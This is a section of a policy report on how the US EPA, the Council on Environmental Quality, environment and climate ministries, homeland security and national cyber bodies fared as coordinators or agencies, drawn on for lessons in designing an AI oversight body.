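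The first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, used his powers within weeks, giving Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit six months to stop breaking water pollution law or face a lawsuit. In June 1972 he banned almost all American uses of the pesticide DDT, although the official who had conducted the hearings recommended against it. The Agriculture Department, whose main concern was farmers' harvests, had run pesticide registration until the transfer. In this case the new primary mandate probably did change the decision, though public alarm about DDT was also at its height.

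The agency never became the integrated body that the Ash Council had designed. The council had advised organising it by function, with one division for research, another for setting standards and so on, because separate offices for air, water and land would recreate the old split. Congress passed separate laws for air in 1970, water in 1972 and waste in 1976, each with its own permits and deadlines, and the agency's main offices formed around those laws. A government that assembles an AI agency from units for data protection, product safety and cybersecurity should expect the same result unless it also merges the laws those units administer.

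### Hostile presidents and the two bodies

The EPA's staff more than doubled in its first decade, from 5,744 in 1971 to 13,078 in 1980, according to the agency's budget table. President Reagan then appointed Anne Gorsuch to run it. *EPA Under Siege* (2023), by EDGI, a group of researchers who track federal environmental policy, recounts how she and Reagan's budget director pushed for deep cuts and broke up the office of enforcement. By 1983 the agency had 10,832 staff, 17% fewer than in 1980.

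The agency recovered because Congress pushed back. The House held Gorsuch in contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste clean-ups, she resigned in March 1983, and Ruckelshaus returned. Staff numbers passed the 1980 level in 1987 and reached 18,110 in 1999.

CEQ fared worse. Reagan cut its staff and budget too, and *Messenger from the White House* (2003), a profile in a health journal, reports that he "virtually ignored" it. GAO had described the council's access to the president as the source of its influence, but no law guaranteed that access, and the council lost it when the president lost interest.

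In February 1993 President Clinton announced that he would abolish CEQ and replace it with a new White House office. Most of the mainstream environmental groups quickly endorsed the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and one of their leaders noted that the new office's staff would attend National Security Council meetings. Clinton could open the new office without a vote, but only Congress could abolish the council, which it had created by statute. After objections and Senate hearings, it never did. The council survived in law with almost nobody in it, and one source for the 2003 profile said its staff had fallen to two.

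| | CEQ staff | EPA staff |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 (1970) | 5,744 (1971) |
| 1980 | 49 | 13,078 |
| Highest | 72 (1971–73) | 18,110 (1999) |
| Lowest after 1980 | 2 (under Clinton) | 10,832 (1983) |

Judging by these figures, a statute seems to be poor protection for a small body. It preserved the council's name and duties, and a later president could refill the office, but it did not keep anyone at work there. If the council had stopped work, few people outside the White House would have noticed for some time. The EPA had more than a statute to protect it, because companies needed its permits, states needed its grants, and congressional committees had their own laws for it to carry out.

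The council's later history also followed presidential interest. OpenTheBooks' *Council on Environmental Quality* lists its yearly spending as about $1 million in 2020 and $9 million in 2023, with an estimated $17 million for each of the next three years. President Biden had promised to elevate the office, and it had teams for climate, conservation and environmental justice, but E&E News' *Inside Biden’s sparsely staffed, high-pressure environmental shop* described it as "woefully understaffed".

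### How the council lost its rules

For more than four decades, the council's most useful power was telling every agency how to carry out NEPA, under an order Carter issued in 1977. Seven later presidents left the order in place, including Trump in his first term, when he used it to rewrite the NEPA rules.

In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, decided on 12 November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington questioned the council's power to make binding rules. The three judges found that the aviation agency and the National Park Service had broken NEPA by approving a plan for sightseeing flights over national parks without writing an assessment or an impact statement. But they spent most of the decision on the council's rules, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *D.C. Circuit Rules CEQ Lacks Rulemaking Authority*. The majority reasoned that NEPA's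 text does not grant the power to make binding rules, and that the president cannot grant it by executive order alone because only Congress can.

Neither side had asked the court to decide this, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, called the opinion unusual in certain respects for that reason. Harvard EELP (2024), the university's environmental and energy law programme, added that two of the judges had overlooked decades of practice, endorsement by Congress and earlier court decisions that treated the rules as binding. Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented in part. Whether or not the majority was right, the agencies' duty to study the effects of their actions survived, and the court enforced it that day, because it was in the statute, while the council's power to define that duty was not.

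On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Carter's order, the basis for the council's rules, and told the council to propose withdrawing them. The council published the withdrawal on 25 February, and it took effect on 11 April. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. It reports that the council received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and that none changed its conclusion that it lacks authority to bind other agencies. The council now describes its role as advisory.

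The council continued to coordinate agencies without binding rules. The main permitting agencies issued their own new procedures in the summer of 2025, and a year later the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* announced that more than 60 agencies had revised or were revising their procedures after the council's review. Such a secretariat can still get agencies across the government to act when the president wants the result. Here the result was quicker approval of projects, close to the opposite of what the council's founders intended.

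The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, gave the council a power it had never had. CEQ's chair can now settle eligible disputes and delays between agencies over permits, and can choose which agency leads a review when they cannot agree. Both kinds of decision are final and no court can review them, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026). This gives the chair the final say that Freeman and Rossi thought somebody must have where conflict is high.

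The same act narrows the duty that gave the council its reach. It excludes more projects from review and allows a state or tribal review to replace the federal one. David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, went through it in October in Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, and concluded that it would "effectively" repeal NEPA, because its limits on lawsuits would make whatever was left unenforceable. That is an opponent's reading of a law no court has yet interpreted. Supporters included labour unions and clean-energy companies, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) reported, although most Democrats in Congress voted against it. The law professor Dan Farber had already judged in October that NEPA was dramatically weaker than three years before, in Farber (2026), in *What’s Left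 of NEPA?*

### An agency with money and fewer people

The EPA entered 2025 with strong statutes, a budget of about $9 billion and hundreds of active grants. Its new administrator, Lee Zeldin, launched an initiative that expanded its work beyond air, land and water to include "energy dominance" and making the country the world capital of artificial intelligence. He also cancelled hundreds of grants, according to Grist's *The fight for the heart of the US Environmental Protection Agency*, and current and former staff told the magazine that the change was thwarting the agency's original mission. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the EPA replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit under the administrator.

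According to the EPA (2025), the administration asked Congress for $4.16 billion for the agency in 2026, a cut of 54%, and for 12,856 staff. Congress refused most of the cut and provided $8.8 billion. The law also requires the agency to maintain enough staff to fulfil its mission and legal duties. Yet the agency's staffing ceiling for 2026 is 12,312, lower than the administration had requested.

Estimates of the EPA's recent staff losses differ because sources count staff differently. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026), by a group of former EPA employees, reports that staff fell by about a quarter, from 16,155 when Trump took office to 12,198 in September 2025. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) uses the government's central personnel data, which show a 14% fall, from 16,990 in December 2024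 to 14,661 a year later. By either count, the loss within a year is close to or above the 17% the agency lost in three years under Reagan.

Enforcement also fell. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, found in court records that the Justice Department had brought 16 legal actions against polluters for the EPA in Trump's first year back in office, according to NPR's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds* (2026). That was 76% fewer than in Biden's first year and 81% fewer than in Trump's own first year in 2017. The EPA called the report erroneous and said it had concluded more cases than in Biden's last year. Both statements may be true, because the watchdog counted new cases and the EPA counted concluded ones. The watchdog also cautioned that a first year is hard to judge. The EPA depends on the Justice Department's lawyers to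 go to court, and at least a third of the lawyers in that department's environment division had left within a year. An agency can therefore keep all its legal powers but be unable to use them because another department is short of staff.

The EPA's commenting role has shrunk as well. In June 2026 its deputy administrator told staff to limit their comments on other agencies' impact statements to matters within the EPA's legal authority. That weakens one of the few formal links between the EPA and CEQ, because the EPA's objections send disputed projects to CEQ.

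### What each form depended on

The record suggests that CEQ had most influence when a statute imposed a duty on other agencies, courts enforced it and the president paid attention. When the president lost interest, the duty continued without the council. The council's role in defining the duty lasted 46 years even though it rested on an executive order, but it ended within three months once a president wanted it gone. A government that wants its secretariat to keep such a power should put it in the same statute as the duty.

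For AI, the equivalent would be a law requiring every ministry to publish an assessment before it buys or approves a powerful AI system, with a small office that writes the rules. That would probably do more than an instruction to coordinate. But it would leave a large gap. NEPA binds government bodies, and reaches companies only when they need a federal permit or federal money. In most countries, companies build and release frontier models without a permit, so a duty on ministries would not cover the decision to release them.

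The duty also has a drawback that the council's supporters tended to underrate. Because opponents of a project could sue over a weak statement, agencies wrote longer ones. In May 2025 the Supreme Court complained in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that a modest procedural requirement had become a "substantive roadblock", and told lower courts to defer to agencies' judgement. Lawsuits made the duty effective but also turned members of both parties against it, and their votes narrowed it in December 2026.

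The EPA's history supports the theory that a legal duty and a large staff make a body hard to abolish, but they did not stop two presidents from turning the agency away from its purpose. Its laws remain in force, so a later administration can hire people and enforce them again, as happened after 1983. Experienced staff take longer to replace than lost funding. Prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, while the agency's budget has not quite doubled. Much of the 1980 budget paid for sewage works, so the comparison exaggerates the fall in what the agency can do, but Congress has clearly not kept its funding in line with inflation.

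### How far one country's record can go

The comparison between the two bodies is imperfect because they never did the same job. In 1980 the EPA had 267 times as many staff as CEQ, which was not asked to inspect factories. The two also helped and constrained each other. CEQ prepared laws that the EPA enforces, and the EPA took over CEQ's routine work on impact statements in 1977, so neither body's record shows what it would have achieved without the other.

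The same politics also strengthened and weakened both the council and the agency. Public concern about pollution was very strong around 1970, and *US Environmental Policy and Politics from the 1960s to the 1990s* (2000) follows the environmental movement's later battles with organised opponents. That concern would have helped almost any body Nixon created, and the air might have become cleaner under a different arrangement. The staff and budget figures in this section measure survival and activity, not whether either form reduced pollution.

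Some of the findings depend on American institutions. A president can revoke a predecessor's order in a day, but Congress sets the budget and judges review what agencies do. In a parliamentary system the government usually controls the legislature, so a statute may protect a body less against a determined prime minister, and a hostile minister may not have to work around the budget parliament has voted. The visibility of pollution also mattered to the agency's recovery in the 1980s. Anyone could see or measure a dirty river, so Congress had a reason to object when enforcement slackened. If an AI agency stopped testing, the lapse might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

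## Environment and climate ministries compared across countries

The American record covers one council and one agency under a single constitution. Since 1970 nearly every country has created a national environment ministry or agency, and a few dozen have created climate ministries, so researchers can compare many more cases. These comparisons are less detailed, because a dataset of 169 countries can show that a ministry exists but rarely what it has the power to require.

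### How environment ministries spread

Sweden founded the first national environment body in 1967. Britain and the United States followed in 1970, and nine more industrial countries did so in 1971. By 1977, 23 industrial countries had one, according to *The diffusion of environmental policy innovations* (Kern, Jörgens and Jänicke, 2001). Countries did not create these bodies simply in response to pollution. Portugal set up an agency in 1971 although the environment hardly featured in its politics. West Germany's new government was looking for reform topics rather than responding to a crisis. It sent officials to study the US Environmental Protection Agency in the spring of 1973 and opened its own Federal Environment Agency the next year.

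Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, followed 43 countries, 25 industrialised and 18 in Central and Eastern Europe. By 2003 all except the United States had an environment ministry, but only 26 had a separate environmental agency, defined in the study as a body that does research, compiles data and advises ministries. New ministries clustered around the United Nations environment conferences of 1972 and 1992, though pollution had not suddenly worsened at either time. Eleven of the 18 eastern countries opened a ministry within three years of becoming sovereign, when they were short of money and officials. Busch and Jörgens conclude that a ministry had become a sign of responsible statehood, but they accept that their evidence, which is mostly timing, is not proof.

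Two statistical studies link the founding of environment ministries to international attitudes. Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000) used event-history analysis, which estimates what makes a country more likely to take a step in a given year. They studied five steps over the twentieth century, including national parks, impact assessment laws and environment ministries, and found that a worldwide change in what people expected of a state explained them better than domestic pollution and wealth did. Aklin and Urpelainen's *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries* (2014) covered 1960 to 2009 and found that countries had strong incentives to found a ministry when they were becoming democracies at a time of high international concern about the environment. An earlier version, described in AidData's *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid* (2010), measured that concern by flows of environmental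 aid, which is a problem because the aid may itself have paid for the ministry.

None of these studies measures whether the ministries worked. The Quality of Government Institute's *Environmental ministry establishment*, a public dataset that extends Busch and Jörgens' figures, gives a country a 1 in the year it founds a ministry and a 0 in every other year. It therefore does not distinguish a ministry with 20 officials and no powers from one with 2,000 and a pollution code to enforce. The nearest evidence on results comes from *Outcomes of global environmentalism* (2012), which found that countries with closer ties to world culture used less chemical fertiliser and pesticide, though the effect varied with a country's position in the world economy. So international norms can change farming practices, but the study did not test the effect of ministries.

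AI safety institutes also spread quickly after a summit. Judging by the evidence on environment ministries, the number of countries with an institute is a better indicator of how far the norm of having one has spread than of how much testing anyone does.

### Japan's agency becomes a ministry

Japan created its Environment Agency in response to disease caused by industrial pollution. Mercury from a chemical factory had poisoned people in Minamata, and smoke from the petrochemical works at Yokkaichi had caused widespread asthma. In 1970 the government set up a temporary headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate the ministries, and a special session of parliament that winter passed or amended 14 pollution laws. The agency opened on 1 July 1971 with about 500 staff. It was part of the Prime Minister's Office, but its head was a minister of state with a seat in the cabinet.

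Japan's Environment Agency set environmental standards, administered the air and water laws, ran the national parks and coordinated other ministries' environmental work. Kern and colleagues class it with the American and Swiss agencies as "ministry-like". But the industry ministry kept responsibility for industrial and energy policy, the health ministry kept responsibility for waste, and many of the agency's officials were on loan from the ministries it was supposed to coordinate. In the 1970s the agency began pressing for a law requiring environmental impact assessments, which the industry ministry and business groups resisted. A bill reached parliament in 1981 but lapsed in 1983. The cabinet adopted guidelines instead, and parliament did not pass a law until 1997.

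Japan's Environment Agency became a ministry on 6 January 2001 as part of a reform started by Prime Minister Hashimoto, not after a pollution scandal. The reform reduced 22 ministries and agencies to 12, merging most of the others. The new ministry took over waste policy from the health ministry and could issue regulations itself instead of through the Prime Minister's Office. It had just over 1,000 staff, about twice as many as in 1971, but most of that growth came before the upgrade. The industry ministry kept energy policy, and with it most decisions about carbon dioxide.

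### China's office becomes a ministry

China started with something much closer to a coordinating secretariat. The table shows how it changed over 34 years.

| Year | Body | Status, powers and staff | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Environmental Protection Leading Group, with an office of about 20 people | Senior officials from several ministries met under the State Council, China's cabinet; the office prepared papers and could order nothing | The 1972 UN conference and pollution of a reservoir near Beijing |
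| 1982 | Bureau inside the construction ministry | It lost its place beside the cabinet | A general streamlining of government |
| 1984 | National bureau, still inside the ministry, plus a commission of ministers | The bureau gained some autonomy and the commission coordinated | The bureau's weakness in dealing with other ministries |
| 1988 | National Environmental Protection Agency | Directly under the State Council, ranked just below a ministry; about 300 staff | Another restructuring, which separated it from construction |
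| 1998 | State Environmental Protection Administration | Ministerial rank but no seat in the State Council; about 200 staff; the commission closed | A restructuring that abolished many industrial ministries |
| 2008 | Ministry of Environmental Protection | Full member of the State Council; about 300 staff | A chemical spill in the Songhua River in 2005, algae in Lake Tai in 2007 and missed pollution targets |

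China's environmental body rose in rank, with a setback in 1982, but its staff did not keep pace. The 1998 reorganisation that gave it ministerial rank also cut about a third of its headquarters staff. In 2008 it had 300 people in Beijing, about as many as 20 years earlier, for a country of 1.3 billion, while the US EPA had more than 16,000. Local environmental bureaus carried out inspections, and they depended on local governments for money and appointments. Local leaders won promotion mainly through economic growth, and a cabinet seat for the ministry could do little to change that. The ministry took over climate policy from the state planning commission only in 2018, when it became the Ministry of Ecology and Environment.

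Both histories show that a weak body can grow stronger, but they are famous because these bodies grew. CEQ stayed a small council for half a century, and bodies can also lose status. EcoWatch reported that in 2022 a new government in Sweden, which had founded the first environment body, put its climate and environment minister under the minister for energy, business and industry.

China's case also shows that rank can be a misleading measure of strength. A study that counted the 1998 change as an upgrade would miss that the environment agency gained a higher title but no additional staff.

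### Why strategies and committees rarely changed other ministries

Environment ministries do not build roads, license power stations or pay farm subsidies. From the late 1980s, governments therefore tried to make the ministries that do these things take the environment into account, an aim researchers call environmental policy integration. Governments could publish strategies, set up committees or change the rules and budgets under which other ministries worked. The first two were much more common.

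Strategies spread even faster than ministries had. The Netherlands wrote an influential national plan in 1989. The United Nations recommended such strategies in 1992 and later set a deadline of 2002. Busch and Jörgens report that ten countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted a strategy or presented a complete draft in 2002. The World Bank had required borrowers to have an environmental action plan since 1992, and by 2003 all 18 of the eastern countries had one. Only ten of them had also written the kind of strategy the UN recommended, which brought no loans. A document written to meet a deadline or qualify for a loan does not necessarily change what a transport ministry does.

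The UN's 1992 recommendations also had an unintended effect. They called for environmental aims to enter every policy area, but Kern and colleagues observe that countries without an environment ministry mostly responded by founding one. Adding a ministry doesn't require rearranging the rest of the government, so nobody has to give anything up.

The European Union made the most ambitious attempt. In Cardiff in 1998, its leaders asked the councils of transport, energy and farm ministers to write strategies for integrating environmental concerns into their policies, and later extended the request to other councils. The resulting strategies varied greatly in quality, and most had no budget and no penalty for ignoring them. In 2004 the European Commission judged the results mixed, and the process faded.

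Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, review the research on why coordination fails. They conclude that ministries usually have the information they need but that the rules reward them for pursuing other goals. An economics ministry is responsible for growth and an energy ministry for supply, and neither gains from pursuing a government-wide goal. In Germany, economic ministries could override climate goals because they controlled budgets. *Pigou in the 21st Century*, an article on the economics of pollution, adds that each ministry faces lobbying from its own sector, and attributes carbon prices that cover only some sectors to this split in responsibility. The EU's emissions trading system, for example, covered power, industry and aviation but left out farming, transport and buildings. These findings qualify the case for a secretariat as a hub, because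 a hub makes information easier to share, and on this evidence sharing information is rarely the main obstacle.

Tools that changed funding or legal duties worked better. From 2005 the EU could cut a farmer's subsidy for breaking environmental rules, so the farm ministries that paid the subsidies had to inspect for compliance. This gave farm ministries an environmental job, though how much it helped the countryside is disputed.

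Germany went further in 2019. Its climate law gave each sector an annual emissions limit and made one ministry responsible for it. A ministry whose sector exceeded its limit had three months to propose an emergency programme. Transport missed its limits for 2021 and 2022. In 2022 the government's independent climate experts found that the transport ministry's programme fell far short, and a political fight over the law followed. The ministries and parties embarrassed by this specific duty had it weakened in 2024, when parliament replaced the annual test for each sector with one that looks at the total over several years.

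In 2025 Germany's new government made the environment ministry solely responsible for climate action. According to Table.Media's *Why Germany's environment ministry is now solely responsible for climate action* (2025), this strengthened that ministry but took pressure off the others. If Lee's objection to narrow agency missions is right, an AI agency would have the same side effect.

### Climate ministries and carbon emissions

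The best evidence linking a ministry to results comes from climate policy. Julian Limberg, Yves Steinebach and Jacob Nyrup followed 169 countries from 2000 to 2021. Thirty-eight established a climate ministry, and 30 still had one in 2021. In the five years before a ministry opened, these countries' average emissions did not differ significantly from those elsewhere. In the year after, emissions were more than 0.36 tonnes of carbon per person lower, and after five years they were 1.06 tonnes lower, according to King's College London's *Dedicated climate ministry helps deliver emissions cuts* (2024).

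Campos and colleagues describe the 1.06 tonnes as a cumulative total. If so, the average saving is about 0.2 tonnes a year, much less than a lasting gap of one tonne. The smaller figure fits another finding in the study, that countries with capable administrations saved 0.15 to 0.20 tonnes per person a year, while the effect in countries with weak ones was indistinguishable from zero.

How the ministries achieved this is unclear. Countries that set one up did not adopt significantly more climate policies than others, or broader ones. Limberg and colleagues suggest that a ministry makes it obvious who is responsible and can press other departments to act. Campos and colleagues emphasise specialisation, since a dedicated ministry directs its staff, budget and monitoring towards one aim. *Mapping variation in institutions for climate policymaking*, a report from the German research project Ariadne,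 criticises studies of this general type for linking institutions directly to outcomes without examining the steps between.

Countries without a climate ministry often divided the work among energy, environment and industry ministries, and the study did not separate those with a strong coordinating office from those with none. The study supports giving one body clear responsibility but does not show that a ministry works better than a good secretariat.

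*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 large or rich economies, which together produce four-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The study used 3,917 policies from 2000 to 2022 and compared each country with itself over time, allowing for trends common to all. Its main measure was emission intensity, the carbon dioxide released per unit of economic output. A given stock of policies was associated with faster falls in intensity where a country had a dedicated energy or climate ministry.

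Intensity can fall while emissions rise, as it did in China, though the main results also held for total emissions. A bigger weakness is that the measure combines energy ministries with climate ministries, and some energy ministries exist mainly to maintain the fuel supply. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues also found similar effects for membership of the International Energy Agency and two other international groupings. Members may learn from one another, but it is also possible that governments that already take the subject seriously are more likely both to create these ministries and to join these groupings.

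They found that countries concentrating their policies on a few sectors reduced emission intensity faster than countries that spread them across the whole economy, which challenges the case for policy integration. The result is sensitive to the disruption of the pandemic but holds for the years before it. A coordinator that asks every ministry for an equal contribution may therefore achieve less than one that focuses on the two or three that matter most.

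### Lead ministries, coordinating bodies and advisory councils

A ministry is only one way to organise climate policy. *National climate institutions complement targets and policies* (Dubash, Pillai and colleagues, 2021) sorts climate institutions into three groups. Purpose-built institutions include new climate ministries. Layered institutions are existing bodies with added climate duties. Latent institutions affect climate policy unintentionally, as a finance ministry's spending rules might. Latent institutions are easy to overlook in AI policy, where procurement offices and competition authorities may shape what companies do as much as the safety institute does.

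The classification comes from case studies of eight countries, four developed and four developing. In *Varieties of climate governance*, Dubash (2021) attributes the forms that emerged to national political institutions, international pressure and the existing bureaucracy. Each country's earlier choices narrowed its later ones. Eight cases show the variety of forms but are too few to rank them.

Guy, Shears and Meckling (2023) offered the first systematic comparison in *National models of climate governance among major emitters*. They compiled a dataset of climate institutions, including science bodies, climate laws and new agencies, and found four national models among high-emitting countries. *Classifying different national approaches to climate governance* (2023), which summarizes the work, reports that the models are associated with climate policy ambition and performance. An association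 across a few large emitters cannot show whether the institutions or the ambition came first. Ariadne also objects that such broad definitions blur formal and informal institutions, making the coding hard for other researchers to reproduce.

Ariadne researchers interviewed 22 experts, about five in each of Germany, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Australia, and described the institutions in place in early 2023. They found that climate laws, advisory councils and parliamentary committees mainly give policymakers a shared understanding of the problem and keep bringing it back onto the agenda through scheduled reports and debates. Few of the institutions dealt with carrying out policy or compensating those who lose from it. Ministries benefited from "climate units" inside other departments, especially powerful ones such as finance. Germany's climate cabinet, a committee of ministers, was dormant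 at the time. All four countries are wealthy democracies that had well-developed climate institutions, so the study can't show what happens without them.

Advisory councils are the hardest to assess statistically. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues tried, but councils existed in only 11% of the country-years they studied, too few to isolate an effect.

Copying a successful institution has also proved difficult. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set binding targets and created an independent committee to check progress. In Global Government Forum's *The missing link*, Dubash said that countries from Ireland to New Zealand had copied British climate institutions and laws. Campos and colleagues describe Ireland's and Finland's attempts to reproduce the act as failures, reporting that weaker monitoring and enforcement and different bureaucracies changed the outcome. Even in Britain, after decades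 of privatisation and cuts, public bodies lacked the staff to carry out what the law required. A country that copied the British AI institute's charter would also need comparable scientists and access to models.

### When concern comes first

Countries that care more about a problem tend to build stronger bodies for it and also to act on it in other ways. All the comparisons of results may therefore credit ministries with good results that are partly due to this greater concern.

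Suppose that 20 of 100 countries care strongly about the climate and cut emissions by 3% a year, while the other 80 cut them by 1%. Suppose also that ministries have no effect, but that 15 of the 20 committed countries have one and only five of the others do. The 20 countries with a ministry then average (15 × 3 + 5 × 1) ÷ 20 = 2.5% a year, and the 80 without one average (5 × 3 + 75 × 1) ÷ 80, or about 1.1%. Ministries appear to more than double the rate of emissions cuts, but the difference arises only because committed countries are more likely to have one.

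Limberg and his colleagues avoid the simplest version of this error by comparing changes within countries and checking that emissions were on similar paths beforehand. Their method cannot rule out that a government's priorities changed at the same time as it created the ministry. For example, a green party may enter government, open a climate ministry and cancel a coal plant in the same year. This is a real possibility, since Jahn's study of 21 industrial democracies from 1980 to 2012 found that the environmental preferences of parties in power affect environmental performance.

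Administrative capacity can distort the comparison in the same way. Meckling and Benkler, in *State capacity and varieties of climate policy*, argue that institutional capacity and room in the budget help determine which climate policies a country adopts. Capable states may find it easier both to run a ministry and to cut emissions. But Campos and colleagues cite research linking better governance to lower emissions in emerging economies and higher emissions in advanced ones.

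*Mapping and Analyzing the Institutionalization of Climate Action in Advanced Democracies* (Bach and Steinebach, 2026) gives three competing explanations for why 30 European countries have built climate bodies since 2000. Parties committed to climate action may create them, in which case studies overstate the bodies' effect. Governments that are failing to cut emissions may create them to get back on track, in which case studies understate it. Or governments may copy countries they have close ties with. Copying is the most useful for research because it depends less on how a country was already performing, but it may also produce the ministries with the least substance.

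Upgrades made for unrelated reasons come closer to a fair test. Japan upgraded its environment agency to a ministry in 2001 as part of a reorganisation of the whole government, and its carbon emissions were no lower in 2007 than in 2000. This is a single case, and the new ministry never controlled energy policy, so the result reflects its limited powers more than its status. Isolating the effect of a body's form is even harder for AI bodies, because ten network members are too few to separate it statistically from the effect of political backing.

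## Case histories from security, nuclear safety and equality policy

Governments have faced the choice between a coordinator and an agency in other fields, and some have tried both in turn. The United States, Israel and Japan each began with a small office near the head of government to deal with terrorism or cyber-attacks, and later built a stronger body. American nuclear policy instead began with a powerful agency whose duties conflicted. Equality policy has the most comparative research, because most countries have an equality office and few of these offices can compel a ministry to act.

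### Homeland security: an office, then a department

Even before the attacks of 11 September 2001, GAO had called for a single high-level focal point for terrorism policy, a national strategy, and a government-wide budget review to find gaps and duplication among the many agencies involved.

President Bush's first homeland security body was close to a coordinating secretariat. On 8 October 2001 he signed an executive order creating an Office of Homeland Security within his own staff offices, and he appointed Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania and a close friend, to run it. The White House had published no charter for the office before that day, which left its duties vague (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Ridge argued that easy access to the president gave him all the authority he needed, but others wanted a statutory mandate with explicit responsibilities (Congressional Research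 Service, *Homeland Security*, 2004).

Ridge's access did produce results. His office helped set priorities for the 2003 budget and negotiated a border security agreement with Canada. But he could only advise on how much agencies should spend on homeland security, and the agencies still answered to their own secretaries. When he proposed merging the border agencies, the departments that would have lost them resisted. The White House also refused to let him testify formally before Congress, on the grounds that he was a presidential adviser, which annoyed the committees that controlled the money.

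In June 2002 Bush, who had resisted the idea of a new department, proposed one. GAO told Congress that month that the plan had merit but that its success would depend on how the government carried it out (*Homeland Security*, 2002). The Department of Homeland Security was established on 24 January 2003. It combined 22 agencies, with an estimated 170,000 employees and a budget of almost $40 billion, according to GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks*. The FBI and the CIA stayed outside the department.

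Congress's budget analysts estimated that the merger would cost about $3 billion over five years, though the White House had expected savings to cover the cost. GAO placed the merger on its list of high-risk programmes as soon as the department opened, because large mergers usually take years to work. By 2004 the department's leaders had to answer to 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress, because few committees had given up oversight of their old agencies.

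The merger also did less visible harm to duties unrelated to terrorism. The merged agencies still had to enforce trade rules, keep shipping safe and help people recover from natural disasters, as GAO noted at the time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles disasters, had reported directly to the president. Inside the new department it lost money, staff and its responsibility for preparedness grants. After the agency responded badly to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, Congress restored much of what it had lost and required its head to have experience of emergency management. The merger was only one cause of the disaster, along with inexperienced leaders and failed levees. Still, the reorganisation led to the neglect of secondary duties that Biber's theory predicts.

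The Department of Homeland Security has lasted more than 20 years, but nobody can say how much safer it made the country. Even the budget increase is hard to credit to it, because federal spending on homeland security had nearly doubled by December 2002, before the department opened, according to GAO. The department also did not end the need for a coordinator. The White House kept a homeland security staff, which President Obama later merged with the National Security Council's staff.

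### Cybersecurity in Israel and Japan

Israel moved from a coordinator to an agency in stages. In 2011 the government set up a National Cyber Bureau in the prime minister's office under Eviatar Matania. Its work included getting ministries, universities and companies to cooperate with the army, the police, the intelligence service Mossad and the internal security service Shabak, according to a Hoover Institution paper.

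The bureau could plan a defence but had no operational force to help a company or hospital under attack. Shabak wanted that job, but Prime Minister Netanyahu decided in 2014 to give it to a new civilian body. The cabinet approved a National Cyber Authority on 15 February 2015. According to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves establishment of National Cyber Authority* (2015), the authority would run a centre to help organisations deal with cyber threats while the bureau continued to set national policy. Matania headed both the authority and the bureau.

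The Israeli cabinet also planned a review of the arrangement, which few of the other governments in these histories did. Its resolution gave the bureau from 2015 to 2017 to build the authority, after which an advisory committee would recommend a long-term structure. Cyber Policy Portal's *National Cyber Security Authority* dates the authority's start to September 2016, so it had operated for only 15 months when the cabinet merged it with the bureau on 17 December 2017. Dombe (2017) reported in *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units* that the new National Cyber Directorate took over policy, operations and the building of defences. Matania was leaving at the time, according to Calcalist's *Israel to Merge Two National Cybersecurity Entities*, so the vacancy may have influenced the merger as much as the planned review did.

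The merger ended the split between strategy and operations but not the dispute with the security services, whose heads had protested earlier that year about the civilian body's proposed powers. A 2018 draft law that would have let the directorate give binding orders to companies drew privacy objections and had still not passed five years later. Israel's directorate therefore acquired the staff and budget of a full agency much faster than the legal powers.

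Japan kept its coordinating body and strengthened it. The National Center for Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity dated from 2015 and sat in the Cabinet Secretariat. According to an expert cited in *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*, in Communications of the ACM, the government had previously defended only its own systems, which left power companies, ports and hospitals largely to defend themselves. In 2023 the centre admitted that intruders might have been reading its email for months.

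In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law on "active cyberdefence", which lets the authorities monitor some communications in peacetime and disable the source of an attack. A National Cybersecurity Office replaced the centre on 1 July, and Prime Minister Ishiba spoke at its opening (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Opening Ceremony of the National Cybersecurity Office*, 2025). The government appointed Yoichi Iida to a new senior post coordinating national strategy. Under a strategy the cabinet adopted in December 2025, all the information the government collects on attacks goes to the new office, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy*. The police and the armed forces, not the office, carry out operations against attackers.

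The new powers take effect in stages in 2026 and 2027, so any judgement is early. The Star's *Japan’s cyber chief warns nation still behind on cybersecurity* (2025) reported that Iida, five months into the job, said he would not be surprised to find holes even in major companies' defences. Raising the office's rank does not produce more experts, and *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* names a shortage of them as the biggest obstacle, particularly of people who also understand diplomacy, military affairs and intelligence.

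Japan's design is a useful model for an AI body. Its office remains a coordinator, but it receives information that other bodies collect, which a secretariat that relies on voluntary cooperation might never see. A government could require its AI testers, intelligence services and sector regulators to report serious findings to one office without giving that office any power over companies.

### Nuclear safety: separating the promoter from the regulator

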